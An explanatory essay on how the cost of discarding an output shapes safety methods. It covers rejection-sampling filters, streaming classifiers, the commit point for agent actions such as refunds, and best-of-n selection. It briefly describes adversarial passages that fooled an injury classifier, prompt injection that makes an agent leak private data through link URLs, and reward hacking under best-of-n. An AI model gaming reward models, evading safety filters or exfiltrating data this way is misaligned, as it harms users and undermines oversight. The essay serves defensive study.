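# How the Cost of Discarding an Output Shapes AI Safety Strategy

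## What it costs to discard an output

Many AI safety methods work by discarding outputs. A filter rejects draft answers that look dangerous, a selector keeps one of several answers, and a monitor or a person blocks an action before the software takes it. The discard cost is everything lost by throwing an output away. It is often about a cent for a paragraph of text, but it can reach hundreds of dollars for an action that has already moved money. A method that works well at the lower cost may be useless at the higher one.

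A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To write an answer, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. Because each token is picked at random, running the same request again usually gives a different answer. Rejecting an answer and sampling a new one is called resampling. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a payment system or a folder of files. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

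### A paragraph and a refund

Suppose a shop uses a model to draft letters to customers. The model writes a paragraph of 250 tokens. Before the customer sees it, a filter rejects the paragraph for misstating the returns policy, and the software requests another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists output at $40 per million tokens, so the new paragraph costs one cent. If the request is 1,000 tokens long, processing it again at $8 per million tokens adds less than a cent.

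Now suppose the shop lets an agent handle returns. *LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a worked example from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a credit card. The agent looks up the customer, reads four orders, finds the tablet and offers to refund the full price to the customer's Mastercard. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. In the example, a software gate checks each proposed change before it runs, but suppose the shop has no such gate and the refund has gone to the Mastercard. Mistakes of this sort are common enough that *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) gives them their own category in a list of agent failures. The category covers wrong refund amounts as well as wrong destinations.

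Getting the money back is awkward. A shop's staff have "a very short window" to cancel a card refund by hand from a web dashboard, according to *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the card-payment processor Stripe. The agent is even more limited. Software can cancel a refund only while the refund is waiting for the customer to act, according to Stripe's reference page for programmers, *Cancel a refund*, and ordinary card refunds never enter that state. Once the window has closed, the shop has to charge the customer again for the full amount and hope that the customer pays.

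Set side by side, the two cases differ in nearly every part of the cost:

| Part of the cost | Rejected paragraph | Refund sent to the wrong card |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | About one cent for a new draft | The tokens for a new set of tool calls |
| Delay | The seconds it takes to write again | However long the customer takes to answer a new charge |
| Abandoned work | Nothing beyond the paragraph | Any later step that relied on the refund, such as a message closing the case |
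| Undoing effects | Nothing | Staff time and a new charge of $989.70 |
| Loss that remains | Nothing | The customer's trust, and perhaps the cash |

### The commit point

The refund is expensive to discard because it has already taken effect. The commit point is the moment an output starts to affect the world outside the system, and discard cost usually rises sharply at that point. For example, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, cancelling a card payment before it completes is free, but refunding it afterwards may incur a fee, and Stripe keeps the processing fee from the original sale.

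Engineers faced this problem long before language models. When a computer in a network crashes, they usually roll the system back to a recorded earlier state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that the outside world cannot be rolled back with it. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed out. Before releasing any output, a system must therefore make sure it can recover the state that produced that output. This is called the output commit problem.

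*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It defines a side effect as committed once it is durable or visible from outside and the software can no longer roll it back automatically. An edited file commits when it moves from a private copy into the real workspace. A message or a request to another company's system commits when it is sent, and an answer commits when it is shown to the user.

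### The parts of the cost

When a developer rejects an output, the discard cost includes the new tokens needed to replace it and the time spent waiting for them. It is easy to count the first draft's tokens by mistake, but those are spent whether or not the developer keeps the draft. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats tokens and time already spent as sunk for this reason, and defines the cost of changing course as the cost of compensating for earlier actions plus the value of the steps thrown away.

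The longer a task runs, the more work is lost when its output is discarded. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, and an error in the first hour of such a run can spoil everything built on it. The amount lost depends on how far back the system must go. Zhai and colleagues tested this by changing a user's instructions partway through simulated tasks. Starting over discarded an average of 11.41 completed actions per run, while going back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions discarded 0.78. An automated judge rated the results about equally (3.17 and 3.07 out of 5). Going back only partway preserved more work but used more tokens, roughly 137,000 per run against 117,000. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment doesn't show what undoing the actions would take in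 a live system.

Discarding an agent's output differs from discarding other outputs because it can require undoing effects. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that payments and messages often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them once they are sent. People can reverse some actions exactly and compensate for others at some expense, but some actions have no remedy. A public message belongs to the last group. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) note in *Can You Undo It?* that people who read the message before its deletion may still know what it contained, even if a backup is restored.

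### When to reject

Suppose an output has probability p of being bad, that using a bad output does harm H, and that discarding it costs D. Using the output carries an expected loss of p times H. Rejecting it costs D for certain. So rejection is the cheaper choice when

p × H > D, or equivalently p > D / H.

The reasoning is standard decision theory. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Elkan also explains why a single discard cost D can apply to both good and bad outputs. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

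If a bad output would cause $10,000 of harm and discarding a draft costs one cent, it is worth discarding any draft with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being bad (0.01 / 10,000). At that threshold, discarding a million drafts costs $10,000, which equals the harm from the one bad draft expected among them. If discarding costs $100, the same money covers only a hundred drafts, so the threshold rises to 1%.

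The rule rests on an unstated assumption that the replacement is harmless. If the next draft has probability q of being bad, rejecting the current one reduces expected harm by only (p − q) × H, so the condition becomes (p − q) × H > D. Even when a new draft costs only a cent, redrawing is worthwhile only if the new draft is less likely to be bad than the old one.

After the commit point, the threshold for rejecting an output rises if part of the loss can't be recovered. Suppose $9,000 of the $10,000 is already gone. The shop loses that money whether or not it acts, so undoing the action can save at most $1,000. With a discard cost of $100, the threshold is now 10% instead of 1%. If nothing is recoverable, as with a secret that outsiders have read, a late rejection isn't worth paying for, however suspicious the output looks.

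The same rule covers deciding whether to hand a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should hand over when its chance of error exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. The eight models they tested, all weaker than today's best, were poor judges of their own accuracy. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition, the model overrated its accuracy, which would make the rule's value of p too low. Telling one small model the four-to-one cost ratio raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length before deciding.

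Fortunately p does not always need to be precise. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where a failed software test means either that a change broke something or that the test fails now and then for no good reason. Ignoring the failure costs two hours of a developer's time if the change was bad. Withdrawing the change costs an hour of rework if it was fine. Asking a person costs fifteen minutes either way. In hours, the expected costs are 2p, 1 − p and 0.25, so ignoring is cheapest when p is below 0.125, withdrawing is cheapest above 0.75, and a person should look at everything in between. An estimate of 0.3 that ought to have been 0.5 changes nothing. (Here discarding is costly only when the change was good, so the developer multiplies that hour by 1 − p instead of counting it in full.)

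### False alarms and misses

A check can fail by rejecting an acceptable output (a false alarm) or by accepting a bad one (a miss). Each false alarm costs D and each miss costs H, so when D is tiny a sensible developer tolerates many false alarms. At the one-in-a-million threshold, nearly every rejected output would have been acceptable. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where refusing a large payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

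The research literature uses "false positive" for both false alarms and misses, because a positive result means only that a check found what it was built to find. Safety filters detect bad content, so a false positive is a false alarm. Anthropic uses the term this way when it reports fewer "false positives" from its biology safeguards. For answer verifiers, which detect correct answers, a false positive is a miss, meaning that a wrong answer got through.

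### What discard cost leaves out

Discard cost is distinct from other things that make an output dangerous, such as the size of the harm it could do. An unsent refund of $10 and an unsent refund of $10,000 are equally easy to discard, but only the larger one deserves much scrutiny. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action with a workable remedy can still do serious harm, or hurt people before the remedy arrives.

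Another factor is the chance of noticing the problem. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a system outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Discarding the message before its release would lose almost nothing, but a check that sees only the final message may have no reason to suspect that the summary came from something secret. Being able to discard outputs easily helps little unless p depends on the actual danger.

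Whether an output can still be discarded also depends on timing. A refund that staff could cancel now may be final by the time anyone reviews it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that a confidence score attached to an agent's last step comes too late to be useful, and that the important question during a run is whether intervening now would change the outcome.

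### Where text and action change places

Text is typically easy to discard, while actions are hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws roughly this contrast. A chatbot's user can ignore a wrong answer and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas a payment "cannot be retracted by editing the next token". But the commit point does not always fall where text ends and action begins.

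An agent's unsent email is easy to discard. Chen and colleagues' system holds such messages in an outbox, and discarding one means redrafting it. After delivery, the sender can only follow up with a correction.

Text is harder to discard once it is on a screen. Many chat products stream their answers, showing each piece as the model produces it. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that with streaming on, forbidden content "may briefly appear" before the checks catch it. The software can wipe the screen, but the reader has already read the words. Displaying a recipe for a poison is therefore irreversible, even when no tool call is involved. Holding each answer back until every check has finished avoids this but delays all answers, including good ones. In a comparison in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first token took almost seven times as long to appear, on average, without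 streaming.

Fetching a web page can leak private data, even though it appears to change nothing and Zhai and colleagues list it among the actions that never need undoing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the site the full address requested, and that websites commonly log those addresses. An attacker who gets an agent to put a customer's private details into the address has them as soon as the request arrives. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their guard flagged all 29, but 11 of them only because it treated web retrieval as a possible leak. Little is lost by stopping a request before it leaves. OpenAI describes a safeguard that either shows the user what the agent is about to transmit and asks for confirmation, or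 blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

A command that an agent has proposed but not run is the clearest case. Chen and colleagues call tool calls the place "where model text becomes a system action", and until the software executes the call, the command is only text. Discarding a command that would delete a folder costs a fraction of a cent, as long as the system requests a different step instead of abandoning the whole task. The gate in *LedgerAgent* intercepts a forbidden change before it runs and returns the reason to the model, which can then propose something else. With that gate, discarding the $989.70 refund would have cost the shop about as much as discarding the paragraph.

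## Filtering text when a rejected draft costs almost nothing

If replacing a paragraph costs a company one cent, it can afford to discard many good paragraphs to avoid sending one bad one. The simplest way to do this is rejection sampling. The software draws a draft from the model, and a separate classifier scores how likely the draft is to be bad. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the software discards the draft and draws another. It repeats this until a draft passes and shows the user only that one. Rejection sampling accepts or rejects each draft on its own, unlike best-of-n selection, which ranks several drafts against each other.

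If the filter rejects a share r of the drafts, the first draft passes with probability 1 − r, the second is the first to pass with probability r × (1 − r), and so on. The average number of draws works out to

1 / (1 − r).

A filter that rejects half of all drafts needs an average of two drafts to accept one, and a filter that rejects 90% needs ten. At a cent a draft, ten drafts cost only nine cents more than one. But the cost rises steeply as the rejection rate approaches 100%, and a filter that rejects 99% of drafts needs an average of a hundred.

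In rejection sampling, a replacement draft must pass the same filter, so its chance of being bad (q in the rule for when to reject) is the rate of bad text among accepted drafts. That rate can be far lower than the rate among all the model's drafts, which makes redrawing more worthwhile.

### A filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of how far a developer can take this kind of filtering. The researchers, mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a system that would almost never make one particular mistake. They picked a simple mistake so that people without special training could recognise it. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. Injuries included illness, death and anything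 at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

The classifier was a separate model, about a ninth the size of the one writing the stories. The team first trained it on roughly 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled as injurious or not. If a contractor was unsure, the team treated the passage as injurious.

The next step was adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and the developers add those inputs to its training data. The team collected three kinds:

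- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if it contained an injury but scored below 5%.
- GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the handwritten passages. The team kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

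The team trained four classifiers to see what each kind of data contributed. The first used none of this data, and each later classifier added one more kind. At each step, the team removed an equal number of ordinary passages so all four classifiers trained on the same amount of text.

The team then set the filter's threshold as strictly as they could without making the stories noticeably worse, rather than fixing an acceptable failure rate. Contractors compared pairs of sentences and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. If filtering did no damage, filtered sentences should win 50% of the time. The team used the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this win rate stayed above 48%.

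For the final classifier this threshold was 0.18%, and the filter rejected any sentence that scored higher. (The score isn't a true probability, because the team had repeated injurious examples during training to balance the data.) The filter rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences, but raters saw no significant loss of quality. When they compared filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 prompts, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, give or take 0.67 points.

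A strict threshold makes sense for fiction because a story can continue in many ways. If the filter rejects a harmless sentence by mistake, there is usually a harmless replacement that is about as good. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of the system's reliability came from being able to set the threshold so strictly, and that other kinds of writing may not allow it.

### How many drafts it took

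The filter rejected about 25% of drafts when it ran on one draft for each of many random prompts, but 50–60% during rejection sampling. The second rate is higher because some prompts are much harder than others, and the hard ones account for most of the drafts in rejection sampling.

Suppose a filter rejects 20% of drafts for 90 of 100 prompts and 90% for the other ten. With one draft per prompt, it would reject 27% of drafts. But getting an accepted sentence for every prompt takes about 112 drafts for the 90 easy prompts and another 100 for the ten hard ones, and the filter rejects 53% of the total. A developer who uses one draft per prompt to estimate how many drafts a filter will require will therefore guess too low. In the story experiment, a developer would have estimated 1.3 drafts per sentence from the 25% rejection rate, but the true figure was between 2 and 2.5.

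The team's test set held 100,033 passages, of which 2,447, or about 1 in 41, were injurious. The final classifier missed two of these and accepted 75.5% of the 97,586 harmless passages, or about 73,700. Roughly 1 in 37,000 accepted passages was therefore injurious, so filtering made injurious text about 900 times rarer. The filter also rejected nearly ten harmless passages for every injurious one it caught, which is still a small loss when the output is text.

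Suppose each rejected draft costs one cent. At 1.5 rejected drafts per sentence, the filter adds 1.5 cents to the cost of each sentence and removes a 1-in-41 chance that the sentence is injurious. The filter is therefore worth using if an injurious sentence does more than about 60 cents of harm. If each rejection cost $100, that figure would rise to about $6,000, and a developer would probably want a looser threshold.

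### How much two misses can show

A rate based on two misses is very uncertain. By the standard calculation for rare events, two observed misses are compatible with a true average between 0.24 and 7.2, so the real miss rate among accepted passages could be anywhere from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The simple count also gives hard prompts too little weight. A prompt whose drafts are nearly always rejected rarely contributes an accepted passage in a test with one draft per prompt, but in use the software keeps drawing drafts until one is accepted. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a failure rate of 2.2 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from zero to 5.6 in 100,000. They warn that even this interval is probably too narrow, because a few unseen misses on hard prompts would raise the rate substantially.

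The two misses were mild. In one, a character remarks that another "didn't look so good" at their last meeting, which might refer to an injury or to drinking. The other mentions a past life, which implies a death.

Adversarial training did not measurably change this rate. The classifier trained without adversarial data also missed two of the 2,447, so the strict threshold accounts for nearly all of the reliability on ordinary stories. Adversarial training did make failures harder to find on purpose. With the rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a passage that fooled the final classifier, up from 13 for the first one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

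People searching for failures still found them, including the researchers. After about an hour of trying, one member of the team produced a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he "died instantly", and the classifier accepted it. A failure rate measured on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how the classifier performs when somebody is trying to make it fail.

### Replies that arrive a word at a time

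Rejection sampling requires that nobody see a draft until it has passed the filter. When an answer is streamed, the reader sees each piece of text as it is released, so the filter has to decide whether to commit to each piece before the rest of the answer has been written.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a filter for this situation at Anthropic. After each token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the software must stop the answer immediately. During testing, a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

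A false alarm also does more harm here, because it cuts the reader off partway through a streamed answer, whereas in the story experiment it only discarded one hidden draft. A long answer also gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later version of the same filter, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged the classifier's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd token would not stop a good answer. They also penalised confident false alarms heavily, because one flag blocks everything that follows.

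The software can still replace the rest of a streamed answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes an option that passes a blocked request to a second model. When the answer is streamed, the reader keeps the text that has already arrived, and the second model continues from there. If streaming is off, the software discards the unfinished draft and the second model starts again without it. Anthropic charges for the abandoned text in both cases.

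If a voice assistant starts speaking before the model has finished writing, the same problem arises, and there is no screen to wipe.

### When every draft fails

Redrawing works only if the model is likely to write something acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues set a limit of 100 draws, after which their system returned nothing. If the filter rejects 60% of the drafts for a prompt, the system will practically never reach that limit, but if it rejects 99%, all 100 drafts will be rejected more than a third of the time.

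Some of the prompts the system failed on were predictable. One ended with a searing pain shooting through the narrator, which is difficult to continue without describing an injury. Others were innocent, such as a potion recipe and a scene in which a man fishing feels a tug on his line. One of the four classifiers rejected every continuation of both. Good continuations surely existed, but the user didn't get one, so the team counted each such prompt as a loss for the filter in the quality test.

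Redrawing makes the system less safe when every draft the model could produce for a request is bad. The story filter missed about 0.08% of injurious sentences. If it has the same independent chance of missing each bad draft, a single draw lets bad text through 0.08% of the time, but up to 100 draws let it through about 8% of the time. So stopping after the first rejection is safer when the request is itself dangerous.

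### Chat filters that refuse

Deployed chat filters generally end the response when they flag something. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules (the "constitution") about what to allow and what to block. In both published versions, a user whose request sets off the filter gets a refusal instead of a new draft, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer.

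Sharma and colleagues set their first prototype to be very strict, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They called refusal rates like this impractically high. The story filter's raters could not tell that it had rejected an even larger share of its drafts.

A later version of the 2025 filter was far more selective. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, because the classifiers had to process all user messages and model outputs.

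Cunningham and colleagues cut both costs by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute because it uses numbers the model already produced while writing. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of queries. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged were therefore allowed through.

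The first stage can be this sensitive because a false alarm from its probe only triggers one extra check, while a false alarm from the second stage denies somebody an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares a first-stage flag to passing a request up to a manager. The developers could accept about a hundred times as many flags at the first stage as refusals at the second.

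They compared four designs, measuring computing cost against the older type of filter and not against the model itself:

| Design | Computing cost (older type = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older type, with separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
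| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final design adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the older type of filter in the table, which refused only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. If some of those refusals were correct, the share of false alarms is below 0.05%.

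Anthropic accepted higher rates when it released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. It tuned the safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. (A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%.) According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and expected many false alarms. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

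Anthropic could tolerate so many false alarms partly because it had made each one less disruptive for users. A blocked request to Fable 5 went to a less capable model, so the user usually got a weaker answer instead of none. This is close to resampling, except that the new draft comes from a model with less dangerous knowledge. The loss may be small for everyday health questions, but not for professional biologists. Even after the update, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for their research because it still blocked topics such as virology and toxicology.

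The customer and Anthropic share the remaining cost. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request only in categories where it has measured few false alarms, which include biology but not cybersecurity. The charge is meant to discourage people from testing the filter's limits on a large scale.

A false alarm can also affect later requests. Once a conversation has moved to the second model, Anthropic's software usually sends new requests straight there for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably block again. If the first block was a mistake, the user may lose the stronger model for the rest of the conversation.

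## Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling draws n drafts, scores them all and uses only the one with the highest score. A filter instead stops at the first draft that passes its threshold, even if the next would have been much better. If each draft costs a cent, drawing 16 costs 15 cents more than drawing one. The drafts don't depend on one another, so the software can draw them all at once and the user waits little longer than for one.

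Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring draft, even when all the drafts are bad and a good filter would reject them all. It also discards the other n − 1 drafts every time, even good ones, so it makes sense only when little is lost by discarding an output.

The score usually comes from a reward model. Developers train this model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Because the score is a proxy for what the developer wants, drawing more drafts can make the result worse on average, which could not happen if the score were perfect.

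### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n changes which answers users receive without changing the model. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence. For each answer, divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under ordinary sampling, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that best-of-n returns, in units called nats. A value of zero means that selection has changed nothing. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

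log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by giving each draft a rank u between 0 and 1, based on how its score compares with everything the model might write. Before selection, ranks are spread evenly over this range. The winning draft has rank u when one of the n drafts has that rank and the other n − 1 rank lower. Selection therefore makes a draft with rank u n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) × log u, and log u averages −1/n among winning drafts, which gives the formula.

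| Drafts (n) | Largest KL divergence | Same figure as a multiple | Chance of outscoring an ordinary draft | Cost of discarded drafts at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.9 times as likely | 80% | 3 cents |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 6.3 times as likely | 94% | 15 cents |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 37 times as likely | 99% | 99 cents |

The third column expresses the divergence as a multiple. With n = 100, a typical winning answer is about 37 times as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling. The fourth column is n/(n + 1), because each of n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best. Going from 16 drafts to 100 costs another 84 cents and raises this chance by only five percentage points.

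Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Once selection returns the better answer nearly every time, drawing more samples changes almost nothing, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because a model is very unlikely to write the same paragraph twice in n drafts.

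The derivation also shows that selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, since u is never more than 1. If one draft in a million is dangerous, the best of 100 is dangerous at most one time in 10,000, however poor the score. But if one draft in a hundred is dangerous, this limit is 100% and offers no protection.

### Why a larger n can make the result worse

Best-of-n can select a draft because it is good or because the reward model scored it too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem as a form of the "winner's curse" in auctions. When nobody knows what an item is worth, the highest bid often comes from whoever overestimated it most, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, drawing more drafts raises the chance that the reward model greatly overrates one of them, and best-of-n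 favors overrated drafts. When the score keeps rising but true quality falls, researchers call the result reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of people's preferences and trained other reward models to imitate it. As selection moved the output further from ordinary sampling, the fixed model's score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

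The amount of useful selection depends on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support at most about 2.3 more nats of selection, roughly the amount added by drawing ten times as many samples. A developer who draws ten times as many drafts because they have become cheaper to generate may need at least ten times as much preference data to benefit.

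Khalaf and colleagues show that a small flaw in the score can have a large effect on best-of-n selection. They collected 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a proxy score that matched true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of answers, plain best-of-n did noticeably worse than a more cautious selection rule once n reached about 50. The cautious rule improved average quality by about 10%.

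A single draft has a 5% chance of landing in the flawed region. The chance that at least one draft lands there is about half with 14 drafts and 92% with 50. Because any draft in that region outscores every draft outside it, a reward model that is right about 95% of drafts can be wrong about nearly every draft it selects.

They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which their algorithm can find. The algorithm needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, which a developer has to get from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every draft.

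Another remedy is to rely less on the score. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n drafts at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be chosen. A single setting adjusts the method anywhere between taking an ordinary draft and plain best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

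### Counting wins instead of average quality

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favorably than earlier theory, which had found it worse than more complicated methods in average true quality. They instead use the win rate, which is how often a perfect judge would prefer the selected answer to an ordinary draft. This measure suits reward models better, since developers train them on comparisons and often have no true numerical score to average.

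Suppose the reward model and the perfect judge disagree about a share ε of pairs of ordinary drafts. Best-of-n can then fall short in win rate because it selects an overrated answer or because it never draws a good one. The limit on the first loss grows roughly in proportion to n × ε, because selection can make a misjudged answer up to n times as likely. The second problem becomes less likely as n grows. If a developer chooses n to balance the two, best-of-n comes close to the best guarantee available to any method that only samples and scores. With ε at 1%, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, selecting overrated answers could lower the win rate by up to 10 percentage points at n = 10. At n = 100 the limit is 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

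Their variant removes this growth in theory. The software draws n drafts, keeps the top 1/M of them by score, and picks one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. The limit on harm from overrated answers is then proportional to M × ε, however many drafts the software draws. Extra drafts soon stop helping much, because the only part of the new bound that depends on n is proportional to 1/n, which is 0.01 at n = 100.

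The developer still has to choose M, and a good choice depends on how accurate the reward model is. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method where a decline at large n is acceptable. Win rate is also an incomplete measure for safety, because it counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as one loss each. A method with an excellent win rate could still occasionally return a disastrous answer.

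### Ranking what a filter lets through

Filtering drafts before ranking them may not prevent disasters, because the filter will miss some bad drafts and the ranking may favour them. In the worst case, the reward model scores every missed draft above every good one. If 1% of all drafts are bad ones that the filter misses, the top-ranked draft is then bad 63% of the time with 100 drafts and 99% of the time with 500.

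Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested the combination on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They drew 256 answers to each prompt from a small open model, removed those that a safety filter rejected, and ranked the rest with a reward model. A separate classifier labeled the returned answers safe or unsafe. With one reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

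In both cases, at n = 256, only about 1.6% of returned answers were unsafe because no safe draft had passed the filter. The other unsafe answers were returned because they outscored a safe draft that had also passed. When the software instead picked at random from the accepted drafts, the unsafe share did not rise in this way. A filter's miss rate, measured on ordinary drafts, can therefore understate the risk when the accepted drafts are then ranked. The developer has to measure the filter and the ranking together, at the n they intend to use.

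Selection can go wrong in the same way when the candidates are physical movements. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in simulated robot tasks in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. In one group of tasks, a faulty scorer cut safe completions from 82% to 70% as n rose from 30 to 75, though a larger n helped slightly on average across all tasks.

### Trying again until a verifier accepts

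Rejection sampling also works for tasks with right and wrong answers, with a verifier in place of the filter. For a computer program, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, which run the program on example inputs and check the results. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, the system only has to draw another sample, but if it accepts a wrong one, the search ends with that answer.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. On an easy task, 60% of the model's samples are right. Out of 100 samples, the verifier accepts the 60 right ones and, on average, 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 6% of accepted answers are wrong. On a hard task, only 5% of samples are right. The verifier accepts those 5 and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 66% of accepted answers are wrong.

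More draws change neither figure. Each new sample has the same chances as the last, so an answer accepted on the thirtieth attempt is no more and no less reliable than one accepted on the first. For the hard task, the results are:

| Most attempts allowed | No answer accepted | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 66% |
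| 10 | 20.9% | 27.3% | 51.8% | 66% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 34.2% | 64.9% | 66% |

With thirty attempts, right and wrong answers each become nearly seven times as likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with having no answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan set out this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), and later work builds on it. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with the original unit tests as the verifier. They used a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. For each exercise, they drew 200 samples from a model and calculated the result of allowing any number of attempts up to 200. A correct program earned one point, and returning nothing earned zero. A wrong program that passed the verifier was penalized 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points.

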